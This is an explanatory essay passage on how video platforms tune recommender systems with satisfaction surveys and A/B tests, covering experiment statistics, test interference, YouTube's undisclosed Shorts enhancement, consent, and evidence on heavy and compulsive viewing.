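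YouTube began using survey answers to choose recommendations in January 2017, according to the Reuters story. It was surveying nearly 10% of its users. One version asked people to place a recent video on a five-step scale, from "one of the best" they had watched that week to "one of the worst". The system then promoted videos it predicted people would rate among the best. It gave less weight to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which people press for varying reasons. Reuters reported that YouTube's main goal was still to maximise viewing time.

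In its 2021 account, written by Goodrow, YouTube describes a measure called "valued watchtime". YouTube asks viewers in surveys to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos with four or five. If someone spends 30 minutes on videos they would give five stars and an hour on videos they would give three, their total watch time is 90 minutes but their valued watchtime is 30. Most viewers don't answer the surveys, so a model predicts the missing ratings. YouTube checks the predictions against survey answers it kept out of the training data.

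### Turning ratings into a reward

Christakopoulou and colleagues, most of them at Google, give the most detailed public account of how this kind of system can work. They first presented it at a workshop in 2021 and published a revised version in 2025, without naming the platform. Only about 2% of people responded to the surveys, and about one in thousands of recorded interactions came with a rating. The team therefore added an imputation network, a model that fills in missing data, to the REINFORCE recommender of Chen and colleagues.

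The network estimates the probability that a person would rate an item four or five out of five. It uses what the recommender has learned from a much larger set of behavioural data. The time someone spent on an item predicted their rating less well than the identity of the item did, and the best predictions combined both with information about the user. Most survey answers were favourable, so a model could do fairly well by predicting that every item would satisfy. To prevent this, the team gave unfavourable answers three to five times as much weight in training.

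The recommender's reward is engagement multiplied by predicted satisfaction. Suppose video X holds a viewer for 12 minutes and gets a rating of 2 out of 5, while video Y holds the viewer for 8 minutes and gets 4.5. X ranks first on watch time alone. Multiplying the minutes by the rating as a fraction of 5, X scores 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 and Y scores 8 × 0.9 = 7.2, so Y ranks first.

In practice the system multiplies by a predicted probability, which may separate the videos less clearly. If the network gives X a 70% chance of satisfying the viewer and Y a 90% chance, X still scores higher, at 8.4 to 7.2. In live tests, plain multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. The team got better results by giving no reward to items with a predicted probability below 75%, however long people spent on them. Under that rule X scores zero and Y still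 scores 7.2.

Christakopoulou and colleagues ran the new model for over a month against one that rewarded engagement alone.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |

The last two rows depend on a separate model's predictions of satisfaction, so they partly use one model to evaluate another. The survey answers and dislikes are better evidence, because they come directly from users and the network did not train on dislikes. All the effects are small, possibly in part because the test changed only one of several candidate generators and left the final ranking model unchanged.

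### Surveys in short-video feeds

*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a different way to use survey answers. TikTok engineers placed surveys in the feed asking whether people liked a video and whether it was suitable for TikTok. Their model predicts how likely each answer is, and the ranking system weights each prediction separately and adds it to the scores for likes, shares and other behaviour. After TikTok launched the model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%.

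Kuaishou asks viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?", and lets them answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of those lead to a click, which leaves fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. To keep the behavioural data from outweighing these answers, the researchers used a separate part of the model for the answers. They then trained the main ranking model to prefer videos that viewers had called satisfying over ones they had not.

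In week-long tests in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time also rose, by 0.56% and 0.46%. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) uses the same questionnaire answers as an approximation of the truth to measure errors in rankings based on predicted behaviour.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) indicates how large such errors can be. Meta asked users how well videos matched their interests and compared the answers with its existing rules for inferring interest. Users agreed with only 48.3% of the matches the rules had identified. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

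Satisfaction and engagement rose together at Kuaishou and Meta, which suggests that platforms don't always have to sacrifice one for the other. But companies are more likely to launch and publicise changes that improve both, so these cases can't show how often the two conflict. A company that uses surveys only where they also raise engagement may just have found a better way to maximise engagement. Accepting a lasting loss of watch time in exchange for higher ratings would be stronger evidence that it puts satisfaction first.

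### How far surveys can be trusted

A survey answer is itself a proxy, and how good a proxy it is depends on who answers, when, and what the question is.

The few people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. To correct for this, Yu and colleagues estimate each person's chance of responding and give more weight to answers from people who rarely respond. An answer from someone with a 1% chance of responding counts ten times as much as one from someone with a 10% chance. This corrects for differences the platform records, such as demographics and past responses. It won't help if people who regret the time they spent watching tend to ignore surveys for reasons the platform doesn't record.

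The platform predicts the answers of people who don't respond, and these predictions can be poor. One platform at the 2023 workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation in answers.

Timing affects what the answers mean. Kuaishou's question can appear after seven seconds of a video, because Li and colleagues want to capture the immediate experience. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, a question about immediate enjoyment would have favoured the "actual" articles, and one about being better off would have favoured the "ideal" ones. A viewer could also give every video four stars and still wish they had gone to bed two hours earlier, which ratings of single videos would not show.

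Some platforms therefore ask users about their whole experience, but changes to ranking rarely have a detectable effect on the answers. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change in 2018 and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that platforms have no effect on well-being, because such experiments can miss effects that occur through changes in society or in what publishers produce.

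The wording of the question also matters. Workshop participants said it is hard to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale, which helps explain why one YouTube survey had options running from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding". *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared how well answers to three questions helped predict whether someone would return the next day. Without a survey, the model was right 78% of the time. Asking how likely people were to come back for similar posts raised this to 83%, while asking whether the video was worth their time made no difference.

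A company that judges survey questions by how well they predict return visits will choose the question about coming back. Users' answers will then serve much the same purpose as engagement data. Bakhshi and colleagues note that they studied only next-day returns and a 14-day live test, so their results do not show that the question captures longer-term value to users.

Satisfaction surveys would leave some problems unsolved even if everyone answered them honestly. In 2017 Goodrow told Reuters that he would love the satisfaction measure to push down videos denying the moon landing, but that "people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things". In 2021 he made the same point about flat-earth videos, which YouTube demotes whether or not their viewers like them. Milli and colleagues found that ranking tweets by users' stated preferences would reduce angry and partisan content but might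 also show people more of what they already agree with.

Surveys are still useful because their errors differ from those of watch time. They can reach people who never like or comment on videos, and low ratings can identify videos that people finished but disliked. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much surveys improve YouTube, because its account of valued watch time omits the share of viewing that qualifies and how closely predicted ratings match the survey answers held back for testing.

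## Automated experiments on viewers and videos

Whatever their objective, engineers mostly use A/B tests to decide whether a change to the recommender brings them closer to it. *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) describes such tests as the technology industry's usual way to evaluate new products and features. A large video platform can test changes far too small for any viewer to notice.

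### One test from start to finish

Suppose engineers want the ranking to favour videos that people finish. A typical test would go like this:

1. Software assigns each account at random to a treatment group, which gets the new ranking, or a control group, which keeps the current one. Each account stays in its group throughout.
2. The engineers change only the weight on finished videos. Apart from that, the groups should differ only by chance.
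3. Before the test starts, they choose a primary metric that the change should improve, such as minutes watched per person per day. They also choose guardrail metrics that must not get worse, such as survey ratings or reports of offensive videos.
4. The test runs until it has enough data, usually for whole weeks because people watch differently at weekends.
5. If the primary metric has risen by more than chance would easily explain, and the guardrails have held, the team launches the change.
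6. A small holdback group keeps the old version for months, so that the team can see whether the gain lasts.

Experiments can use a primary metric other than watch time. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes tests of changes meant to help more videos find an audience. The primary metric was the number of videos that passed a threshold of positive responses within seven days or three months, with viewers' experience as the guardrail.

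### How many people a test needs

Some people watch for hours a day and others for a minute, which makes a small change in the average hard to detect. Zhou and colleagues give the standard formula for the number of people needed in each group:

*n* = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, and δ is the smallest effect the engineers want to detect. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the change being tested has no effect. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ.

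Suppose people watch for an average of 40 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 60 minutes. To detect an increase of 0.1%, which is 0.04 minutes or 2.4 seconds, each group needs 16 × 3,600/0.0016 people. That is 36 million per group, or 72 million for the whole test, which is 3.6% of the 2 billion daily viewers that YouTube reports. Detecting a 1% increase would take only 360,000 people per group. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) points out that detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, so only the largest platforms can tune their systems this finely.

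The formula assumes independent observations, which is reasonable for separate people but not for many visits by the same person. When Zhou and colleagues at Apple allowed for this, they found that one test needed four weeks instead of the one week the formula gave.

Guardrails that rely on surveys are much less sensitive than watch time. For a yes-or-no answer, σ² is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who say yes. If 80% of answers are favourable, and the platform surveys a tenth of each group of 36 million and gets a 2% response rate, it has 72,000 answers per group, enough to reliably detect a fall of about 0.6 percentage points. If one viewer in 400 stopped being satisfied, the survey would miss the change more than three-quarters of the time, although the same experiment could detect 2.4 extra seconds of viewing. A guardrail that shows no decline may therefore have had too little data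 to detect one.

### How small gains add up

If a platform launches 100 changes and each raises viewing by 0.1%, the total increase is 1.001¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 10.5%. The average viewer goes from 40 minutes a day to 44.2. Each team sees a gain of only a few seconds, and nobody has to decide that people should spend four more minutes a day on the platform. YouTube's 150 small changes in 2016 added up in a similar way, though its executives had set the total as a goal. Even without such a goal, a rule that accepts changes that increase viewing and rejects those that decrease it will push viewing up.

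However, adding up test results exaggerates the drift, because teams launch the changes that did well in tests, and some of those did well by luck. A change with a true effect of 0.05% would show a statistically significant gain about 29% of the time in the test above, and its measured effect in those cases would average about 0.09%. Gains can also fade, or two changes can fill the same spare minutes of a viewer's time. A holdback group avoids these problems by measuring the combined effect directly.

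*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that Netflix ran on 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every update Netflix released.

| Measure | Effect of the updates |
|---|---|
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
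| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays | −1.2% |

The researchers measured concentration by squaring each title's share and adding up the squares, so the figure is high when a few titles dominate. Viewing moved away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly to the next 45%, while viewing of the less popular half hardly changed. Aridor and colleagues explain that a recommender suggests hits when it has little evidence of a viewer's other tastes. A better model can learn more from the same evidence, but there is still too little evidence from the least popular titles.

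An increase of 0.37% in two months would compound to about 2.2% a year if it continued at that pace, which is slower than a hundred launches of 0.1% would suggest but still a steady rise. It is less clear whether subscribers got more out of the extra hours. They gave a thumbs-up to 0.57% more titles, but the share of plays that received one fell slightly, probably because the extra plays were of titles they cared less about. All six authors worked for Netflix. Its catalogue is tiny and professionally made compared with YouTube's, so the shift towards moderately popular titles may not occur on YouTube.

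### What tests miss

Some effects take longer to appear than a test lasts. When Facebook removed quality terms from its ranking, activity rose at first and fell later. *PinEqualizer* (2026) reports the opposite pattern at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. Showing people new material of unknown quality reduced engagement at first, but comparison with a long-term holdback group showed that later gains in retention outweighed this loss. Pinterest uses that comparison as its main measure and relies on faster proxies to decide on individual launches.

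A longer test doesn't reveal harms that nobody measures. If a change makes people sleep less or neglect their homework, the platform may record only that they watched more.

Creators' responses are also hard to test. A change that reaches 1% of viewers barely alters a creator's audience, so the creator has no reason to make different videos. After a full launch, the same change may alter what creators produce. Both groups of viewers in an ordinary test also choose from the same videos, so, as *Long-Term Value of Exploration* notes, the test cannot measure how a change would affect which videos are available.

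The two groups can also influence each other through the data they generate. Recommenders keep learning during a test, often from everyone's behaviour. If the treatment group watches a new video and enjoys it, the control group's recommender may learn to show that video too. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

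This error can make a harmful change look good. Suppose the current recommender sometimes tries out unproven videos. These trials reduce each viewer's daily viewing by one minute, but training on data that includes their results increases it by three. Engineers test a version without the trials. Training on that version's data alone would increase daily viewing by only one minute. During the test, both versions train on an equal mixture of the two kinds of data, which increases daily viewing by two minutes for each version.

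| Minutes per viewer per day | Current version | Version without trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of trying out videos | −1 | 0 |
| Value of the shared data during the test | +2 | +2 |
| **Net effect during the test** | **+1** | **+2** |
| Value of the data if everyone has this version | +3 | +1 |
| **Net effect if everyone has this version** | **+2** | **+1** |

The test shows a gain of one minute, but launching the new version would cause a loss of one minute. The new version did well in the test only because it could use what the old version had learned.

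Brennan and colleagues, most of them at Google, found signs of this interference in a real experiment. A large recommender system promoted recent content more strongly in countries that made up 25% of the test. In the other countries, viewing of recent content rose more where people's tastes overlapped more with those in the treated countries. The researchers warn that this before-and-after correlation does not rigorously prove the cause. In the worst cases they simulated, estimates of how often people accepted recommendations were nearly ten times too high.

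Engineers can reduce the problem, but each method has a cost:

- **Separate training data** keeps the two models from learning from each other, but each then has less to learn from, and one may suffer more than the other.
- **Assigning whole countries or clusters of similar users** keeps most of the influence within a group. The results are less precise, because there are fewer units to compare.
- **Dividing both viewers and videos** lets 5% of viewers, say, see only 5% of the videos. This shows how a change affects the videos, but *PinEqualizer* objects that it gives people a worse selection and limits how many tests can run at once.
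- **Reweighting the shared data**, which *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes, gives each model less of the data that it would probably not have generated itself. Engineers must then estimate those probabilities, which Brennan and colleagues think may be difficult in practice.

### A campaign against late-night viewing

One of China's largest short-video platforms tried to persuade people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, generally under 30 seconds long, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. from 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost stopped once a user received one clip, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user receives in a day.

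*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app in those late-night hours and 2.18% more time overall. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign, but the effect on total use faded after about six weeks.

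Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Luo and colleagues therefore estimate a much larger effect on people who received a clip because of the boost, including a 93% increase in late-night use. That increase is measured against an average that includes people who never open the app at night, so the increase over these viewers' own usual use was probably smaller. It would still be a surprisingly large response to one short clip, which is a good reason to repeat the experiment elsewhere.

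Their explanation is that the algorithm learned from the campaign. It had rarely shown some people celebrity videos, so it had little evidence of whether they would like them. The clips provided that evidence, and the recommender went on to choose videos that suited these people better. Several findings fit this account:

- The effects continued after the boost ended.
- In the eight weeks after the campaign, the treatment group's feeds contained relatively more videos about games (3.9%) and anime (2.5%), and fewer about books (−2.4%). Kinds of video that people with a taste for celebrity content already tended to see gained the most.
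- Time spent on live streams, which the boosted feed does not rank, did not change.

The researchers inferred this learning from the recommendations rather than observing it inside the model. People also became more likely to watch what the app showed them in almost every category, not just those related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the app choosing better videos within each category, but they cannot rule out that the celebrities made people fonder of the app in general. The share of celebrity videos rose most among people who had previously seen a moderate number of them, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant, so this adds little support for their explanation.

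Interference probably made the measured effect smaller, because the control group's recommendations could also benefit from what the system learned. Luo and colleagues think the distortion was limited, since only a tenth of users were in the treatment group.

Whether the campaign succeeded also depended on the metric. It would have succeeded if the platform had counted how many people received a reminder, and it would have been a different kind of success if the primary metric had been total time on the app. Only late-night use showed that the campaign had failed at its stated purpose, and even that didn't measure how much people slept or whether they felt worse. Removing the boost also didn't return people to where they had started, at least for several weeks.

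### Testing titles and thumbnails

YouTube lets creators run A/B tests too. According to YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, a creator can upload up to three titles, three thumbnails or combinations of both for one video. YouTube shows the options to different viewers at the same time for up to two weeks, then shows everyone the winner. If there is no clear winner, it uses the first option the creator uploaded. Creators can always override the choice. The tool doesn't work for Shorts.

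The winning title or thumbnail is the one that produces the most watch time. PPC Land describes the measure as watch time per impression, so a thumbnail with fewer clicks can win if its viewers stay longer. YouTube says a good title or thumbnail helps people understand what a video is about, so they don't waste time on the wrong one.

Comparing thumbnails by watch time is an improvement on counting clicks because it makes it harder to win with a misleading thumbnail. But an honest thumbnail that helps people find a quick answer could still lose to one that attracts people with more time to spare. YouTube's *Optimize & evolve* suggests that creators let the platform test "what grabs attention and drives watch time".

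Many videos get too few impressions for a useful test. Telling a click-through rate of 5% from one of 5.5% takes about 32,000 impressions per option, by the formula for yes-or-no outcomes. Watch time varies more than clicks do, so comparing it generally takes even more impressions. YouTube tells creators that a test with no winner is normal. It also recommends testing older videos first, to limit the damage to a channel's views if one option does badly.

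Creators choose to run these tests, but in 2018 YouTube ran one on their thumbnails without asking them. It replaced creators' thumbnails on all videos with automatically generated ones for 0.3% of viewers, according to Knight, in *YouTube is addressing clickbait thumbnails and content creators aren't amused*. Many creators were angry. 9to5Google's *YouTube could save a lot of creator frustration* reported that YouTube had announced the experiment beforehand, in a brief post on a Google forum.

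### Shorts that changed after upload

In June 2025, viewers began to notice Shorts in which faces and hair looked unnaturally smooth. The musician Rick Beato thought a clip of his interview with the guitarist Mike McCready looked filtered. In August another musician, Rhett Shull, who had about 750,000 subscribers, posted a video about similar changes to his own Shorts and those of several well-known channels. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts* (2025), he said viewers might think the creators were using AI, and that altering his work without his consent or knowledge eroded his audience's trust in him and his own trust in YouTube.

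Rene Ritchie, who handles YouTube's relations with creators, replied that it was an experiment on some Shorts that used "traditional machine learning technology" to remove blur and noise. Allison Toh, a YouTube spokeswoman, told The Atlantic that the enhancements did not use generative AI. Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, told the BBC that YouTube was trying to obscure its use of AI, since machine learning is a branch of AI.

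YouTube's distinction between sharpening a picture and generating a new one is meaningful, but it doesn't answer the complaint about consent. Android Authority's *Notice a weird beauty filter on Shorts?* (2025) reported that creators were not notified and could not turn the processing off. YouTube compared the changes to the processing that smartphones apply to photographs. TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* objected that a phone does this before the user sees the picture, whereas YouTube altered videos that creators had already approved and uploaded. Some creators had made their videos blurry on purpose. One, known as Mr. Bravo, complained that the process had removed the grain he uses to imitate VHS tape, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

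On 26 August, Ritchie said that YouTube was working on a way to opt out. YouTube's current help page, *Video & audio quality enhancements*, says that the company may enhance videos automatically and that creators can turn this off in their channel settings, but only for future uploads. A separate feature uses AI to increase the resolution of older or low-quality videos. According to YouTube's *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens*, the company offered an opt-out for this feature from the start and promised to keep the original files and let viewers choose the original resolution.

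### Experimenting without specific consent

A company can change its recommender for everyone without asking, so it seems odd to require consent for each experiment that tries a change on 1% of people first. The experiment exposes fewer people to a bad change and makes it easier to notice that the change is bad. Without a control group, for example, the Chinese platform might have blamed the rise in late-night use on the May Day holiday, which fell during the campaign.

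There are also practical objections to asking for consent. Most changes are trivial, and people who had to approve hundreds of them would soon stop reading the requests. Telling people exactly what a test changes could also alter their behaviour. A platform can still make a fair comparison if it asks first and then randomly assigns those who agree to two groups, though the result may not apply to people who refused.

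Critics can reply that an experiment is more than a small launch, because the company decides what to measure and gains from the answer, while the people in it bear the risk, often without knowing they are taking part. They learn nothing about a particular test by agreeing to general terms of service, and they cannot leave a test they don't know about. Koskie (2025) points out in *YouTube’s AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated* that viewers of the altered Shorts knew as little as the creators did. The creators had a further grievance because the altered videos appeared under their names. YouTube could easily have asked them, as it already does for title and thumbnail tests.

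Consent would not have prevented every problem, though. Most people would probably have agreed to a bedtime reminder, since nobody expected it to keep them up. They would still have needed someone to watch for harm, stop the campaign and check on them afterwards. The case for specific consent is therefore stronger when a company can foresee a risk or alters someone's work than when it slightly adjusts a ranking weight.

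Letting viewers opt out of all experiments would be a less demanding alternative. They would still get the changes the platform launched, but it would not test changes on them first. Experiments on a platform as large as YouTube would lose little precision. If a tenth of its 2 billion daily viewers opted out, 1.8 billion would remain, 25 times as many as it takes to detect a 0.1% change in the example above.

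## Heavy use, habit and compulsive use

When a change to the recommender makes people watch longer, some will be glad of the extra time, some won't notice it, and some will have been trying to stop. People in public debates often use "addiction" for all three cases, which makes it hard to say what would count as evidence of it.

### Four terms and the evidence each needs

| Term | Meaning | Evidence needed |
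|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | Watching for longer than a stated threshold | Records of time spent |
| Habit | Opening the app or watching on in response to a cue, with little thought | The same behaviour after the same cue, even when the person has no particular wish to watch |
| Self-control failure | Watching more than one had decided to | A plan made beforehand, and viewing that exceeds it |
| Addiction | A lasting loss of control, in which watching crowds out other parts of life and continues despite serious harm | A clinical assessment of control, harm and duration |

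Compulsive use is use that continues even though the person wants to stop or is harmed by it. It includes addiction and many milder cases. A platform's records can show heavy use and give good hints of habit, but someone has to ask viewers to find out whether they want to stop or are being harmed.

Clinicians disagree about whether the last row of the table applies to social media. Paul Schmidt, a lawyer for Meta, told a Los Angeles jury that some researchers doubt that social media addiction exists or think the word "addiction" doesn't fit well, though he accepted that many mental health professionals believe in it (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Google lawyer on YouTube*). The *Christakis report* (2026), by one of the plaintiffs' experts, distinguishes addiction from habit and says problematic use can be habitual, compulsive or addictive.

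The number of viewers counted as addicted can vary greatly with the criteria used. Google's *Literature Review* (2018), an internal summary of outside writing on video and well-being, repeats an estimate that one in five teenagers would qualify as addicted if psychiatric criteria were applied to watching gaming videos. Either the disorder is very common, or criteria written for other behaviour wrongly classify many enthusiastic viewers as addicted.

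### Three viewers

Ruth is retired and watches four hours of woodworking videos a day, and is happy to do so. She is a heavy user by almost any threshold and probably has a habit, since she sits down with her tablet after breakfast without thinking about it. Nothing suggests that she has lost control. That would change if she planned to watch for only an hour each day, or if she were missing medical appointments.

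Cristos Goodrow, the YouTube vice president, described a case like Ruth's in his own family. He testified that his children watch five to six hours a day and that it is "very good" for them, according to ABA Journal's *On witness stand, YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6*. He may be right, but he works for the company and is speaking for his children.

Daniel is 16, watches videos for 30 minutes in bed and is tired at school. His viewing would not count as heavy use under any threshold. Comparing his sleep on nights when he watches and nights when he doesn't would help show whether the videos keep him up. In a study of teenagers reported by Medical Xpress (2022), half an hour in bed with phones, laptops, tablets and YouTube delayed lights out by 7 to 13 minutes, while traditional television was associated with earlier bedtimes. If Daniel is losing two hours of sleep, he is either far from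 typical or watching because he can't sleep. If the videos do keep him up and he keeps watching anyway, his use is compulsive in the sense defined above, even if he has never tried to stop.

Maria might watch for only 40 minutes a day, but she has deleted the app four times and reinstalled it each time within a week. Neither Ruth nor Daniel has shown this repeated failure to stick to a decision. Before calling her addicted, a clinician would also want to know how long this has gone on and how much harm it has done her.

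Minutes watched would therefore rank these three almost backwards. A platform that looked for trouble among its heaviest users would find Ruth first.

### How design lowers the cost of continuing

YouTube's autoplay starts another video unless the viewer stops it, whereas viewers previously had to choose and click on one. The fullest public account of how YouTube saw this feature is *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a court filing by school districts suing the company. The filing is partisan, but it quotes internal documents with page references. YouTube introduced autoplay in 2015 and switched it on by default for everyone, expecting this to "generate more WT" (watch time). Soon afterwards it credited autoplay with 16% of desktop watch time. A later presentation called it "the single most impactful launch in YouTube history".

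Staff also noted that autoplay's share of watch time doubles at night. Some of that may be video playing to people who have fallen asleep, which would be a poor measure of engagement. One internal review suggested that limiting autoplay at night "could result in sleep savings". In 2021 YouTube turned autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17. The change protects only those who are signed in and have given their real age. Anyone can switch autoplay off, as YouTube's *What are a few examples of digital wellbeing tools?* points out, but most people don't change most default settings.

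An endless feed has no bottom of the page, where a viewer might have paused to decide whether to continue. Aza Raskin, who invented the infinite scroll, testified that it was "an intentional removal of stopping cues" and compared it to a glass of wine that keeps refilling. According to the school districts' brief, a YouTube witness confirmed that time on the platform rose when the list of suggestions beside a video became endless.

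Notifications make it easier to return to an app, because the viewer no longer has to remember it or think of a reason to open it. Women and girls told YouTube's researchers that notifications prompted much of their morning and evening use. Checking one at bedtime commonly led to "mindless scrolling".

Personalised ranking makes the next video more appealing, so viewers give up more when they stop watching. Aridor and colleagues expected more relevant suggestions at Netflix to lead people to watch more and to find more of what they watch through recommendations. Ruth would call that good service, but it makes the app harder for Maria to put down.

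For *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 American users of the mobile app. Autoplay and recommendations were the main features that made them feel less in control, while search and playlists made them feel more in control. In 13 design sessions, people who came to YouTube with a specific purpose preferred versions that gave them greater control. The same person may want quite a different app when looking up how to fix a dripping tap than when relaxing after work.

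### Experiments on autoplay, limits and memory

An experiment can show how much viewing depends on a feature, which the 16% figure cannot do because some viewers would have clicked on another video anyway. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports a trial with 76 American Netflix users in which switching autoplay off significantly reduced key measures of viewing. In UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix's autoplay*, senior author Marshini Chetty calls it one of the first studies to isolate autoplay's effect.

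The result is good evidence that autoplay causes some viewing. It applies only partly to YouTube, because Netflix often plays the next episode of a series the viewer chose, while YouTube plays whatever its recommender selects. Less viewing also does not by itself mean that people were better off.

*Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on stronger measures, such as time limits and lockouts that make people complete a task before continuing. These also reduce screen time, but users often dismiss the timers, turn off reminders or abandon the lockout apps because they feel controlled. In one reviewed study, people reported 21% less distraction when researchers disabled features such as infinite scrolling. Changing the app may therefore suit people like Maria better than locking it, since she has already shown that she can undo a lock.

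A laboratory experiment suggests one reason why people watch for longer than they planned. In *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues (2023) tested prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something one has planned. Sixty people worked on a task that required it and took a break in which they used TikTok, Twitter or YouTube, or did nothing. Performance fell significantly after TikTok but not after the other three kinds of break. The researchers attribute this to the combination of short videos and rapid switching between subjects.

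If the effect extends to everyday plans, a viewer who meant to stop at eleven might forget to. *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (2026) makes this connection. But the experiment measured performance on a set task after one short session, with about 15 people per group if the groups were equal in size. It did not test whether anyone forgot to stop watching or whether there was lasting damage.

### What the 2025 meta-analysis found

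Studies that compare heavier and lighter users include many more people. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (2025), a meta-analysis by Nguyen and colleagues in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined results on short-form video from 71 studies with 98,299 participants. Heavier users did worse on measures of cognition, with an average correlation of −0.34, according to the summary in *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026). The correlation was −0.38 for attention and −0.41 for inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse.

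A correlation of −1 or 1 would mean that one measure perfectly predicts the other, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it doesn't help predict the other at all. Squaring −0.38 gives 0.14, so use statistically accounts for about 14% of the differences in attention, a moderate association by the standards of psychology. Dolan (2025) reports in *Large meta-analysis links TikTok and Instagram Reels to poorer cognitive and mental* that more use also went with more anxiety, stress and depression. esanum's *TikTok and Co* reports no statistically significant link with body image or self-esteem.

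"Use" covers two different measures here. Silicon Canals reports that time spent had only a weak link to cognition and a weaker one to mental health, while the stronger associations came from questionnaires about habitual, hard-to-stop use. This fits the three viewers, because Ruth's four hours would score high on time and low on the questionnaire. *Association between short-form video use and mental health* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer meta-analysis that followed contradictory results from earlier studies, also separates problematic from routine use.

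The correlation between compulsive watching and weak inhibitory control may also be partly circular, because the two measures capture nearly the same thing. Questionnaires on compulsive watching measure, in effect, whether people struggle to hold back an impulse. People with weak inhibitory control will tend to say they do, regardless of how videos have affected them.

Most of the studies look at people at a single point in time, which leaves at least three explanations open:

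- Short videos may weaken attention, for instance by training people to expect something new every few seconds.
- People who already find it hard to concentrate may prefer short videos and find it harder to stop.
- Something else may cause both. A teenager who sleeps badly because of trouble at home may be inattentive at school and on the phone half the night.

All three could be true at once and produce the same −0.38. Following people over time would help show which change comes first. Randomly assigning some of them to watch less for several months would be better still, if they complied.

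*The Cognitive Divergence* also cites a 2025 study in which adolescents who watched more than three hours of short video a day scored two standard deviations below their age group on attention. That would put the average heavy viewer below roughly 98% of their peers. This figure needs extra care because the gap is much larger than the pooled correlation of −0.38 would suggest. That correlation predicts a shortfall of about three-quarters of a standard deviation even for people whose use is two standard deviations above average.

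### What YouTube's staff wrote

Lawsuits have made public several internal documents on heavy and unwanted use. The advocacy group Tech Oversight collected extracts in *YouTube* (2026), but in its captions it often claims more than the extracts support.

| Document | What staff wrote | Tech Oversight's caption |
|---|---|---|
| *Screen Time & Tech Addiction Strategy*, 2018 | About 10% (32 million) of users aged 13–24 "habitually watch > 2 hours / day" | These users were "trapped in habitual heavy use" |
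| *2019 Strategy Offsite Two Pagers* | Driving more frequent daily use is "not well aligned" with efforts to improve wellbeing | Daily use is "fundamentally incompatible with digital wellbeing" |
| *Teen (Unsupervised) Viewer Wellbeing and Safety*, draft, August 2024 | Concerns about prolonged unintentional use are "loudest on short form content" | "Infinite Feed Identified as Direct Cause of Teen Sleep Displacement" |
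| *Effects of Watching Digital Videos on Viewer Well-Being*, 2018 | Short videos give "a 'quick fix' of dopamine" | YouTube's researchers mapped out "an internal 'Addiction Cycle'" |

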